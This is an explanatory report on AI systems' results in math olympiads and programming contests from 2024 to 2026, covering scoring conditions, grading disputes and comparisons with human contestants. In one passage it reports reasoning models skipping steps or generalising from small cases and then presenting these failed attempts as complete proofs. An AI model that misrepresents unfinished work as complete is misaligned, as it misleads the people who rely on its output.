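In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two systems on that year's IMO problems: AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, which handles only geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that chose the problems, marked the solutions. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of the contest, which only five students solved.

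The machine worked under different conditions from the students, though. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged a year later that experts had to translate the problems into formal languages and the proofs back, and that the computation took two to three days. The students had nine hours. The result established that a machine could find proofs of olympiad difficulty, but it is much weaker evidence of where that machine would have placed in the contest.

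### Right answers and bad proofs in early 2025

Language models that reasoned in ordinary prose seemed to be a long way behind. In March 2025, Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues gave six reasoning models the problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a national contest with the IMO's format and marking scale, within hours of the exam. Each model tried each problem four times, and human judges marked nearly 150 solutions. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reported that every model averaged below 5% of the points and that no solution earned full marks.

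Some of the same models answered most AIME questions correctly. On USAMO problems, they skipped crucial steps as obvious or generalized from a few small cases without proof, and they presented these failed attempts as complete solutions.

A fairly simple explanation for the contrast is that AIME scores and the usual training reward both depend only on the final answer. When a problem asks for the smallest number with some property, a model can try small cases, find a pattern and give the right number. A USAMO marker would give that perhaps one point out of seven, because nearly all the credit is for showing that no smaller number works.

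USAMO problems are also much harder than most AIME problems, so scores would have dropped even if the two contests had used the same format. The comparison therefore overstates how much of the failure was due to the need to write proofs.

The gap between final answers and proofs lasted through the summer. *MathArena* tested about 50 models on seven competitions. The best of them (GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) outperformed the top 1% of human participants on the contests that ask for a final answer, but no model it tested reached 40% on the proofs of IMO 2025.

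### Gold-medal scores in July 2025

Two unreleased systems did far better on those IMO problems. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six, for 35 points. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. The gold cut-off was also 35. According to Scientific American, only 26 of the 630 students scored higher, including five with a perfect 42.

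The conditions were much closer to a student's than in 2024. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, quoted on Willison's weblog, said the model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in prose over two sessions of four and a half hours each, with no tools or internet access. Google DeepMind's system also worked in prose and within the time limit, but Google had given it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on how to approach IMO questions.

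Three former IMO medallists marked OpenAI's proofs at the company's request, while IMO coordinators, who settle the students' marks, graded Google's. The IMO president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score and said the graders had found the solutions clear and precise. The strictness of the marking mattered a good deal because both systems had five complete solutions and no other points, so losing a single point would have meant silver instead of gold.

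Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the proof gap closed so quickly because it was never as wide as it looked. In March, models such as o3-mini already seemed to have many of the ideas needed for the USAMO problems and to need only minor improvements to turn them into proofs. Deep Think later solved one of these problems, which rated 30 on an informal scale of olympiad difficulty that runs to about 60.

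The best support for this view comes from Huang and Yang's *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, which used models that were already public. A model writes a proof, lists any errors in it under a separate prompt, and revises it. These steps repeat until the proof passes several checks or the run ends without an accepted proof. Choosing the best of 32 attempts gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about 32% of the points on IMO 2025, Grok 4 about 21% and GPT-5 about 38%. With the checking and revising, each model solved five of the six problems.

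The procedure did not retrain the models, so they must already have been able to produce the main ideas. They had lacked a reliable way to discard bad arguments and repair promising ones. The procedure also used much more test-time compute, which accounts for some of the improvement.

Developers have since built the same practice into training, as DeepSeek did with its 2025 proof verifier. Clauday's *MaxProof* describes how MiniMax, another Chinese company, trained one model to write proofs, check them and repair them. MiniMax tuned the checker to accept very few bad proofs, because a lenient one would spoil everything that depended on it. The system scored 35 on IMO 2025 and 36 on USAMO 2026.

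Small models can do this as well. According to BestHub's *100k‑Token Natural‑Language Reasoning Enables a 30B‑A3B Model to Reach Olympiad Gold Level*, SU-01, a model with only 30 billion parameters, scored 35 on both the 2025 IMO and USAMO 2026. Its solutions to the USAMO problems were around 100,000 tokens long. The USAMO results are the better evidence, since solutions to the 2025 IMO problems had been online for months. SU-01 passed the 25-point cut-off for the top award at USAMO 2026 about a year after *Proof or Bluff?*, in which no model had come near that standard.

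### The problem that defeated the 2025 systems

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind solved Problem 6 of IMO 2025, and it was nearly as hard for the students. TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that 569 of the 630 scored zero on it and six solved it completely.

The problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The tiles can be any size, but their sides must lie on grid lines and they must not overlap.

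An obvious first attempt leaves the diagonal uncovered. This creates a staircase-shaped region on each side, and each staircase needs 2,024 tiles because no single tile can cover two of the corner squares along it. The minimum for this arrangement is therefore 4,048 tiles, or 2n − 2 for a grid of side n.

Small cases seem to confirm the formula. For grids of side 1, 2 and 3, it gives 0, 2 and 4, and these really are the smallest possible numbers. For side 4 it gives 6, but five tiles are enough. In this picture each letter marks one tile and the dots are the uncovered squares:

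```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

The tiles form a pinwheel around a square in the middle. Since 2025 is 45 × 45, the same arrangement works on the full grid, with 44 × 44 = 1,936 square tiles of side 45 and 176 rectangles along the edges. The total is 2,112, slightly more than half the obvious answer.

A solver still has to prove that no arrangement does better. Go down the grid row by row and write down which column is uncovered in each, which gives a list of 2,025 different numbers. Let a be the length of the longest increasing sequence you can pick out of the list in order, skipping as many numbers as you like, and let b be the length of the longest decreasing one. A theorem that Paul Erdős and George Szekeres proved in 1935 implies that a × b is at least 2,025, so a + b is at least 90. The remaining and harder step is to show that any such arrangement needs at least

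2025 + a + b − 3

tiles. For the diagonal, a is 2,025 and b is 1, which gives 4,048. For the pinwheels both are 45, which gives 2,112.

The problem therefore misleads anyone who extrapolates from the smallest cases, a habit that *Proof or Bluff?* had found in the models. Checking doesn't help much either, because a careful checker can reject a false proof that 4,048 is the minimum, but someone still has to think of the pinwheels with little hint from the failed proof.

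Problem 6 is in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, as were both problems that Google's systems failed to solve in 2024. Axiom (2026), a company that builds AI for mathematics, wrote that many engineering teams had more or less given up on combinatorics problems.

### Perfect scores in 2026

The students at IMO 2026 sat their papers in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July. The gold cut-off was 29, according to British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). Seven of the 666 contestants scored 42, as The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports, and so did several AI systems. The label "42 out of 42" covers quite different tests:

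| System | Score | Who graded it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers | A branch of the model in a custom system with tools, under a time limit |
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO organisers | A system built for the contest, with tools, under a time limit |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | Three AI models, then human experts | No tools, 256,000-token limit |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, run by Cline | 42 | AI models | Best of several attempts at each problem |
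| Claude Fable 5, run by Cline | 41 | AI models | Best of several attempts at each problem |
| Kimi K3, run by Cline | 35 | AI models | Best of several attempts at each problem |
| AxiomProver, Kimi K3, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic, run by Deedy Das | 42 each | Not stated | Not stated |

RedNote, a Chinese social media company, and Huawei took part in an official process. The organisers gave companies the problems only after the students had finished and set a deadline for solutions, but the published accounts do not give the time limit. RedNote said the rules also prohibited any human intervention. The nearest thing to an IMO statement is a quotation from Dolinar congratulating Huawei on "a perfect score of 42 points", in the company's announcement as carried by 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026).

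Both entries were specialised systems that used tools. 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, says Huawei's system was optimised for the contest and could use software for algebra and for drawing geometric figures. van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, explains that RedNote put a branch of its model in a system that repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. RedNote released a different version of the model in August, so its results may not match those of the contest entry.

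Both companies said they were first. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits RedNote, while 钟 credits Huawei, whose announcement appeared on the evening of 21 July, a day before Chen's article. The order of press releases doesn't show who solved the problems first, and neither company has published the time of its submission. The claims could both be true as worded, since RedNote claimed the first perfect score by a large language model and Huawei the first by an AI agent. But RedNote's model was also working inside a larger system with tools, so the distinction is rather small, and the fairest description is that they share first place.

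The remaining runs took place outside the official process. Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, announced on LinkedIn that four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot (Kimi K3) and Axiom, had each scored 42. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and the news report of his post does not say who marked the proofs. Axiom's system, AxiomProver, is in principle the easiest to trust because it writes proofs in Lean, so people need only confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

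Kimi K3's conflicting scores are a reason for caution about informal marking. Das gave it full marks, but Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports only 35, even after taking the model's best attempt at each problem. Cline, which makes a coding tool, had two AI models mark the proofs without telling them which system wrote each one, and a third settled disagreements. It published the full solutions. The scores may differ because the two runs used different settings, or because one set of graders missed gaps that the other caught. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 42 looks more secure because, according to Cline, other groups have reproduced it.

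Cline also found that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model whose parameters anyone can download, scored 30, one point above the gold cut-off. Its best run cost 12 cents. This is a borderline gold at most, because the margin was small, an AI did the grading and the run was chosen from several attempts. The model solved Problems 1, 4 and 5 completely and lost points only on Problems 2, 3 and 6, where the median student scored one, zero and zero. The problems that were difficult for people were still broadly the ones that were difficult for the weaker models.

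### Whether the comparison with students is fair

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who won IMO gold as a boy, set out the main objection on the day of OpenAI's announcement in July 2025. He asked readers to imagine a team leader who bends the rules for six students. The leader might give them several days or rewrite the questions in a more convenient form. The leader might also let them use computers and textbooks, let them work on each problem together, and nudge them when they went wrong. The leader could then submit only the best of their six solutions, or quietly withdraw if none was good enough. The students would still have written every solution, but a team that could not have won bronze under normal conditions might now win gold.

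Tao argued that an AI result means little unless we know which of these liberties its developer took. 刘 (2025), in *AI模型取得国际奥数竞赛金牌级成绩*, reports that Tao found the progress exciting but wanted reproducible data to support it.

Several of Tao's examples almost exactly describe Google's 2024 result, which relied on translated problems and days of computation. The 2025 systems avoided both, but other departures from normal contest conditions remained possible. Deep Think explores several lines of argument at once and combines them, much like the cooperating students in Tao's examples. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* notes that the organisers could not confirm how much computing power the companies had used, or whether people had helped.

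The official grading was also less formal than it sounded. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. When marking students' work, coordinators use confidential marking schemes and confer with team leaders and one another to keep marks consistent. No formal agreement covered the AI entries, and a company whose system had done badly could have chosen not to report the result.

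Parts of this have reasonable replies. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* responds to the point about hints by noting that human contestants get vastly more preparation aimed specifically at the IMO. Four and a half hours is also not the same resource for a student and a data centre, so there may be no such thing as equal time. The amount of computing would be a better measure, but the companies did not disclose it for 2025.

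Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5 on the 2026 problems deals with more of Tao's concerns than any other result. Anthropic gave the model no tools and no system for checking and revising its proofs. It had the model write four separate solutions to each problem, and an attempt counted as correct only if all three AI graders accepted it. They accepted all 24. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, which Anthropic had specified in advance, and gave each of them 7 out of 7. Nobody could have produced that score by picking the best of many attempts, because there were no failures to discard. (One attempt did run out of tokens, and Anthropic repeated it at a lower effort setting.)

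The 24 successes are also evidence of reliability, since a model with a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt would succeed on all 24 only about 8% of the time. But the attempts cover only six problems, so they show that the model was reliable on this exam and are weaker evidence of how reliable it would be on the next one.

Cost no longer looks like much of an objection either. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score of 42 came from a run that cost $3.23, though Cline's figure excludes the attempts it didn't use. Whatever computing the 2025 systems needed, a perfect score in 2026 did not require a large company's budget.

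Selective reporting is harder to rule out. RedNote and Huawei were the first companies to announce results from the official process, and there is no public list of those that entered and did worse. The official entries also used tools that students are not allowed to use, and Anthropic chose its own test and its own experts. But the main doubt in 2025 was whether a model working alone in prose, without picking its best attempts, could perform at the level of a gold medallist, and a model did so on the 2026 problems.

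The IMO cannot show whether these systems are better than the best students, because the maximum score is 42 and seven teenagers also achieved it, each in a single attempt.

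## The record in competitive programming, 2024 to 2026

Programming contests can show whether AI systems outperform the best human contestants, a question the IMO leaves open. The human winners of programming contests usually fall short of full marks, so an AI system can finish ahead of them. By August 2026, systems from OpenAI and the chip company NVIDIA had done so.

In 2022, before reasoning models existed, DeepMind's AlphaCode became the first system to perform competitively against human entrants. According to *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025), AlphaCode wrote around 100,000 programs for each Codeforces problem and picked ten to submit. It performed at about the level of the top 54% of participants, slightly below the median. AlphaCode 2 wrote up to a million programs per problem and did better than 85% of participants.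 Only a small fraction of the programs were correct, so much of the systems' performance depended on choosing which ones to submit.

### OpenAI's Codeforces ratings

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025) estimated Codeforces ratings for several of the company's systems.

| System | Estimated rating | Percentile of Codeforces users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 808 | 11th |
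| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with its full selection strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

o1-ioi was a version of o1 with further reinforcement learning on programming problems. The extra training alone brought it to 1807. Rejecting any program that failed the examples printed with the problem raised the rating to 2092, and an elaborate selection procedure added only another 122 points. Human contestants run the printed examples as a matter of course, so most of the gain from selection came from a precaution that any competent programmer takes.

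OpenAI ranked the early o3 among the world's top 200 active competitors, but it was still far below the best humans. By the Elo formula, a player with its rating of 2724 would finish ahead of one rated 4000 about once in 1,500 contests. The best human competitors solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

None of these systems took part in a live Codeforces contest. OpenAI simulated 12 past contests, all later than the models' training data, and calculated where each system would have ranked. It allowed ten submissions per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed every test. This is a little generous, because people see only the results of preliminary tests during a contest. Codeforces also gives more points for faster solutions, which favors a model that can work on every problem at once. To reduce that advantage, OpenAI gave o3 the median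 score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. It estimated that o3's real speed would have earned a higher rating. The first choice raises o3's rating and the second lowers it, and only a live entry could show which effect is larger.

A simulated rating also depends on which contests the developer chooses. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a small reasoning model, estimated the model's rank in 40 rounds from 2025, some of them from the easier Division 2. In one Division 2 round the model would have placed first of 12,948, and in another 20th of 11,032. Both results translated into a rating of 2216. The strongest players were presumably missing from these Division 2 rounds, so even first place could not show that the model was much better than 2216.

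OpenAI's results for individual problems show a good deal about o3's abilities that its overall rating leaves out. Codeforces rates problems by difficulty on the same scale as its players. o3 solved one problem rated 2900, which most grandmasters would fail to solve, in 690 of 1,162 attempts. It solved another, rated only 1700, in 9 of 1,162. Despite these large exceptions, problems that are hard for people were usually hard for o3 too.

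### IOI 2024: choosing among 10,000 programs

In a live test at the 2024 IOI, the organisers gave o1-ioi the same conditions as the contestants, including the limit of 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI's engineers split each problem into subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs per subtask. Nearly all the difficulty was then in choosing which 50 programs to submit for each problem.

The model first wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The pipeline kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, and collected 256 inputs for each subtask. It then ran every candidate program on these inputs and clustered those with identical outputs. The correct outputs were unknown, but programs that agree on all 256 inputs are probably the same solution, so submitting several of them would waste attempts.

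The pipeline then reranked the programs, using a learned scoring function to estimate the quality of each one and deducting points for failures on the printed examples or errors on the generated inputs. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it. OpenAI had tuned these penalties by replaying earlier IOIs. The pipeline submitted the top program from the top cluster, rotating through the subtasks from hardest to easiest. Once it had solved an easy subtask, it discarded any program for a harder one whose output differed from the accepted program's on the easy inputs.

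With this pipeline, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 points, which put it at the 49th percentile and just short of a bronze medal. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 points in total on average, so the pipeline added 57.

OpenAI also tried the system with 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy. It scored 362.14, just over the gold threshold of about 360. This was not a gold-medal performance, because OpenAI was in effect using the official tests to select the best programs, which no contestant can do. But the result shows that the system's weakness was in selection, since the model had written programs good enough for gold but could not identify them.

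o3 did much better on the same problems with less help. OpenAI tested it after the event, on a version trained before the contest took place. The model received each problem whole and wrote about a thousand programs for it. OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had reasoned longest, and they scored 395.64.

OpenAI's explanation is that o3 had learned to check its solutions. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that solved the problem by brute force, trying every possibility. A brute-force program is far too slow for the official tests but simple enough to trust. In an example from the paper, o3 generated random strings of one to four letters, ran both programs on each and compared the answers. If the answers differ, the fast program is probably wrong, and o3 can repair it before submitting. Experienced human contestants do the same. o3 acquired the habit through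 reinforcement learning, without OpenAI programming it in.

This replaced the hand-built pipeline, but o3 still made about a thousand attempts at each problem. For the Codeforces rating, too, a learned scoring function helped choose o3's ten submissions from 1,162 attempts. The later contests show much more clearly that AI systems could perform at this level without a pipeline designed for the contest.

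### The contests of 2025

The conditions of the main contests in 2025 and 2026 were as follows.

| Contest | Time | Submissions | Best AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 | Two five-hour days | 50 per problem | 6th place (OpenAI) | 1st place |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Five hours | 20-minute penalty for each rejected attempt at a problem later solved | 12 of 12 problems (OpenAI) | 11 of 12 |
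| AtCoder heuristic final 2025 | Ten hours | One every five minutes | 2nd place (OpenAI) | 1st place |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2026 | Two days, with no submissions overnight | One every five minutes | 1st place (OpenAI) | 2nd place |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | Seven hours | Five-minute penalty for each wrong attempt | 8,300 points (OpenAI) | 4,300 points |
| IOI 2026 | Two five-hour days | 50 per problem, one per minute | 535.4 points (NVIDIA, unofficial) | 498.27 points |

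According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*, OpenAI entered the online track of IOI 2025 with an ensemble of general-purpose reasoning models, the best of which had just reached gold level at the IMO. OpenAI did not train a model specifically for the IOI. The system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. Swisher Post's *OpenAI scores gold in one of the world's top programming competitions* adds that the system had no internet access, and that the only software built around the models was for choosing submissions and interacting with the scoring system.

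Choosing which programs to submit still mattered a great deal for weaker models. Samadi and colleagues at NVIDIA tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (its parameters can be downloaded by anyone), on the same IOI problems after the contest. The model wrote 5,000 programs per subtask, and submitting 50 at random scored 300.10. The researchers then clustered the programs, much as OpenAI had done in 2024, and added a tournament in which the model compared programs from different clusters in pairs and picked the better one. This raised the score by nearly 150 points to 446.75, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

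At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI, quoted on Willison's weblog, said that the system's first answer was right on 11 problems and that the hardest took nine submissions. The system submitted its programs to an official judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. GPT-5, which was already public, solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the remaining one.

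Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems at the same contest, enough for second place among the university teams. The margin between people and machines was thus at most one problem. The conditions were not quite equal, because each team has only one computer and can't code several problems at once, while an AI system can work on all 12 in parallel. Still, getting 11 right at the first submission is much better than o1-ioi's performance a year earlier.

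Humans won one major contest in 2025, AtCoder's heuristic final. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat 11 other finalists and an OpenAI model that had led for most of the ten hours. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* gives Dębiak's score as about 1.81 trillion points and the model's as 1.65 trillion, a lead of 9.5%. That percentage is a poor measure of relative ability, since the scale is specific to the problem. Dębiak was "barely alive" by the end. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* set no penalty for resubmission, so the contest rewards steady improvement, which gives an advantage to a machine that never tires.

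Before the next final, an agent from Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, won a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people. The agent used models from several other companies and found a method that beat the problem setters' own. This was an ordinary contest, with a less selective field than the final.

### AtCoder 2026: first place in both finals

AtCoder's 2026 finals are the best evidence that AI systems have passed the strongest human programmers in contests of this kind. AtCoder announced the finals beforehand as a match between people and an OpenAI system, and offered a bonus of 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the system and won. OpenAI therefore could not have kept a bad result quiet, as it could have done at the IMO. The human contestants were also stronger than the school students who compete at the IOI.

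The heuristic final came first and ran over two days. AtCoder barred submissions between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. (*World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*). According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the organizers chose a problem meant to favor humans, but OpenAI's system still won easily. Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to judge.

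The algorithm final took place the next day. A year earlier, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter that division. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists five problems, A to E, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300. The best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300, and none of them solved C or E. The top human must therefore have solved A, B and D, even though D was worth more than C. So the problems that the system solved and the finalists couldn't solve in seven hours were not necessarily the ones that the organisers thought hardest.

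The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that the system made several failed attempts at problems D and E in the first two hours, then solved D after about three hours and E later. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said these two problems were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. In earlier contests, the system had usually finished within an hour. Dębiak thought the slow progress was new, because earlier systems had either found a solution quickly or made no progress at all.

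Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small amount of added software that let it use more test-time compute. It had no internet access. He also said that six months earlier OpenAI could not have solved most of the problems. OpenAI did not reveal how much computation the system used in either final, so the comparison is fair in time limit and rules but not necessarily in cost. OpenAI also sponsored the event, though AtCoder's automatic judge leaves little room for favoritism.

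### IOI 2026: NVIDIA's specialised system

The IOI result of August 2026 was less official but much better documented. Xu Qiwen won with a score of 498.27 among nearly 400 contestants in Tashkent, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reported 535.4 for NVIDIA's system. The gold threshold was 361.12.

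NVIDIA reports that it ran the system during the contest, before the problems became public, with the contestants' time limits and no internet access. The system was not an official entrant and the IOI did not supervise the run, so NVIDIA's account is the only evidence that it followed the rules.

The core of the system was Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, a model with 550 billion parameters. NVIDIA fine-tuned it to imitate reasoning and programs written by GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that was better at these problems. NVIDIA did no further reinforcement learning on programming because it would have cost too much at that size.

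For the contest itself, NVIDIA used a method called GenCorrect, which works in five rounds:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system discards those that do not compile.
2. The system groups similar programs and picks ten that differ as much as possible.
3. It submits these ten and receives their scores on each subtask.
4. It shows the model the best score so far on every subtask, along with three of its earlier programs. They are chosen to preserve what already works, to help with the remaining subtasks and to keep some variety.
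5. The model writes a new set of programs with this information, and the next round begins.

Five rounds of ten use up the 50 permitted submissions. GenCorrect uses the results to write better programs, whereas o1-ioi, in OpenAI's 2024 pipeline, wrote all its programs first and used the results only to choose among them. On the IOI 2025 problems, a general version of Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC averaged 343.9 points after one round and 502.0 after five. The method helped much less on ICPC problems, where the judge reveals only whether a program is right. The average number solved rose from 9.0 to 9.6 and then stopped rising.

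For the live run, NVIDIA expanded the last round to 1,000 programs per problem and ranked them on test inputs that the model had generated. It also reduced the precision of the model's numbers, which lowered its score on the IOI 2025 problems by 6.6 percentage points with one program per problem but made it generate text 3.7 times as fast. NVIDIA evidently expected the extra attempts to more than make up for the lower accuracy.

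At its peak the system used 760 of NVIDIA's most powerful processors. Ficek and colleagues state that the time and submission limits were equal but the resources were not. After the contest they ran the standard version of GenCorrect five times on the same problems, and the scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with an average of 521.72. The lowest was just below Xu's, so the system would not have won every time. The average suggests that the special adjustments for the live run were not decisive, though the standard version is also designed for programming contests.

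A smaller NVIDIA model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. With one program per problem, it scored 130 on IOI 2025 before the special training. Training on examples written by another company's model raised that to 280, reinforcement learning added 11 points, and GenCorrect brought the total to 468, above the gold threshold. Reinforcement learning may have contributed more than those 11 points. The model that wrote the examples was itself a reasoning model, so the examples may have passed on much of what it had learned through reinforcement learning.

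OpenAI's and NVIDIA's results together suggest that elaborate contest systems mostly make up for weaker models. OpenAI needed such a system in 2024, but by 2026 a small amount of added software was enough. NVIDIA started from a model that was far from winning unaided, so it needed an elaborate one. OpenAI's wins are therefore more relevant to what a general reasoning model can do, even though NVIDIA's published method is easier to examine.

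### The hardest problems

In June 2025, shortly before the run of strong contest results, researchers including olympiad medallists released *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a collection of competition problems for testing models. With one attempt per problem and no tools, the best model solved 53% of the medium-difficulty problems. No model solved any of the hardest problems, those rated above 3000.

OpenAI's own figures show how this could be consistent with o3's rating of 2724. Its simulated contests included 22 problems rated above 3000. The model solved these in 1.3% of attempts, but with 1,162 attempts at each problem and ten submissions, it solved three of the 22. A model given one attempt and no way to run code would solve almost no problems this hard, while a system that can make many attempts, check them and select among them would sometimes succeed. The two tests used different problems, so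 the comparison is only approximate.

Scores have since risen substantially. In single-attempt tests by Ficek and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b solved 66.4% of the problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, DeepSeek V4 Pro 78.2% and GLM-5.2 83.8%. These figures cover the whole benchmark, including easy problems, so they do not measure how many of the hardest ones the models can solve. The AtCoder algorithm final is better evidence on that, at least for a system with plenty of test-time compute.

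A small informal test in November 2026 gives some idea of what newer models can do with a single prompt. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) describes a test of three models on a problem from a Codeforces Division 1 round held five days earlier. Only one of the 519 contestants, a player rated 3659, had solved it, with ten minutes left. The problem is about a game in which two players knock out each other's pieces, and the solver has to find a rule for who wins because there are too many positions to search.

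GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon returned one after 15.5. Both found the same rule, which starts by comparing the size of the players' largest pieces and then the number of pieces of that size each player has. Claude Opus 5.5, with its tools switched off, stopped after 7.5 minutes without an answer. Its output contained a conjecture and a request to check it with a brute-force program, a kind of check that o3 had learned to use two years before.

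The contestants had two hours for seven problems, while each model had only this one to solve. The testers also marked the programs themselves instead of submitting them to Codeforces. Both programs matched a brute-force solution on 10,000 small positions, but that solution could handle no more than four pieces a side. The testers checked six larger inputs only by comparing the two programs' answers, which matched, so they would have missed an error common to both.

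## How fast the crossing was, compared with earlier ones and with the resources spent

AI had already passed the best humans at several games, and at one kind of image recognition, before it did so in programming contests. In 2020, researchers at AI Impacts, which had argued that the human range is wide, estimated when AI first matched a human beginner at each of these earlier tasks and when it matched or passed the best human performance they could find.

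| Task | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956: a program that could probably beat novices | 1994: six draws with the world champion | About 38, at least 33 |
| Chess | 1957: an Elo rating of about 800 | 2006: a higher rating than any human | About 49 |
| Go | 1987 or earlier: better than a human beginner | 2017: a win against the top-ranked player | More than 30 |
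| StarCraft | 1998: able to beat someone who had recently learned the game | 2018: a win against a strong professional | About 20 |
| ImageNet (naming what is in a photograph) | 2012: better than untrained people | 2015: better than a trained person | 3 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to a television demonstration. The main evidence that the program played well is a story that IBM's share price rose when the company showed it to shareholders. The paper dates the end to a match that a program won only because the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew with cancer. For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied on informed guesses about the early programs, which did not play in tournaments. For StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) took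 the starting date from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The professional who lost in 2018 had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit, so that crossing was not quite complete.

ImageNet is the obvious exception, partly because of the humans chosen for comparison. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used five people, the researchers and a few friends, as its untrained humans. Their median score was 81% with five guesses per picture. The trained human was the better of two annotators who had studied the categories, and had an error rate of 5.1%. Nobody spends a lifetime learning to label photographs, so this standard is much easier to beat than a Go champion. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts, treats the same 5.1% as average human performance. It counts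 AI as superhuman only from 2017, when AI's error rate had fallen to about half that level.

ImageNet is also the only case that looks much like Yudkowsky's chart. Image classifiers took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and then three more to pass a trained one. Chess programs played like human beginners almost as soon as they could play a full game, and then took half a century to beat every human player.

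### When the clock starts

In chess, a different starting point cuts the crossing time by more than half, from 49 years to 21. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses the earlier starting point, a rating of 800, which is typical of a beginner. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts in 1984, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list begins, with a machine rated 1631, slightly better than an average player at about 1500. A program on this list passed human levels in 2005.

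The two sets of ratings aren't strictly comparable, but together they give a rough idea of the pace. Chess programs gained about 31 points a year from 1957 to 1984, and about 58 a year from then until 2006, when the best program was rated 2902 and the best human 2851. Over the next 14 years they gained about 47 a year. The pace didn't change suddenly near the top of the human range.

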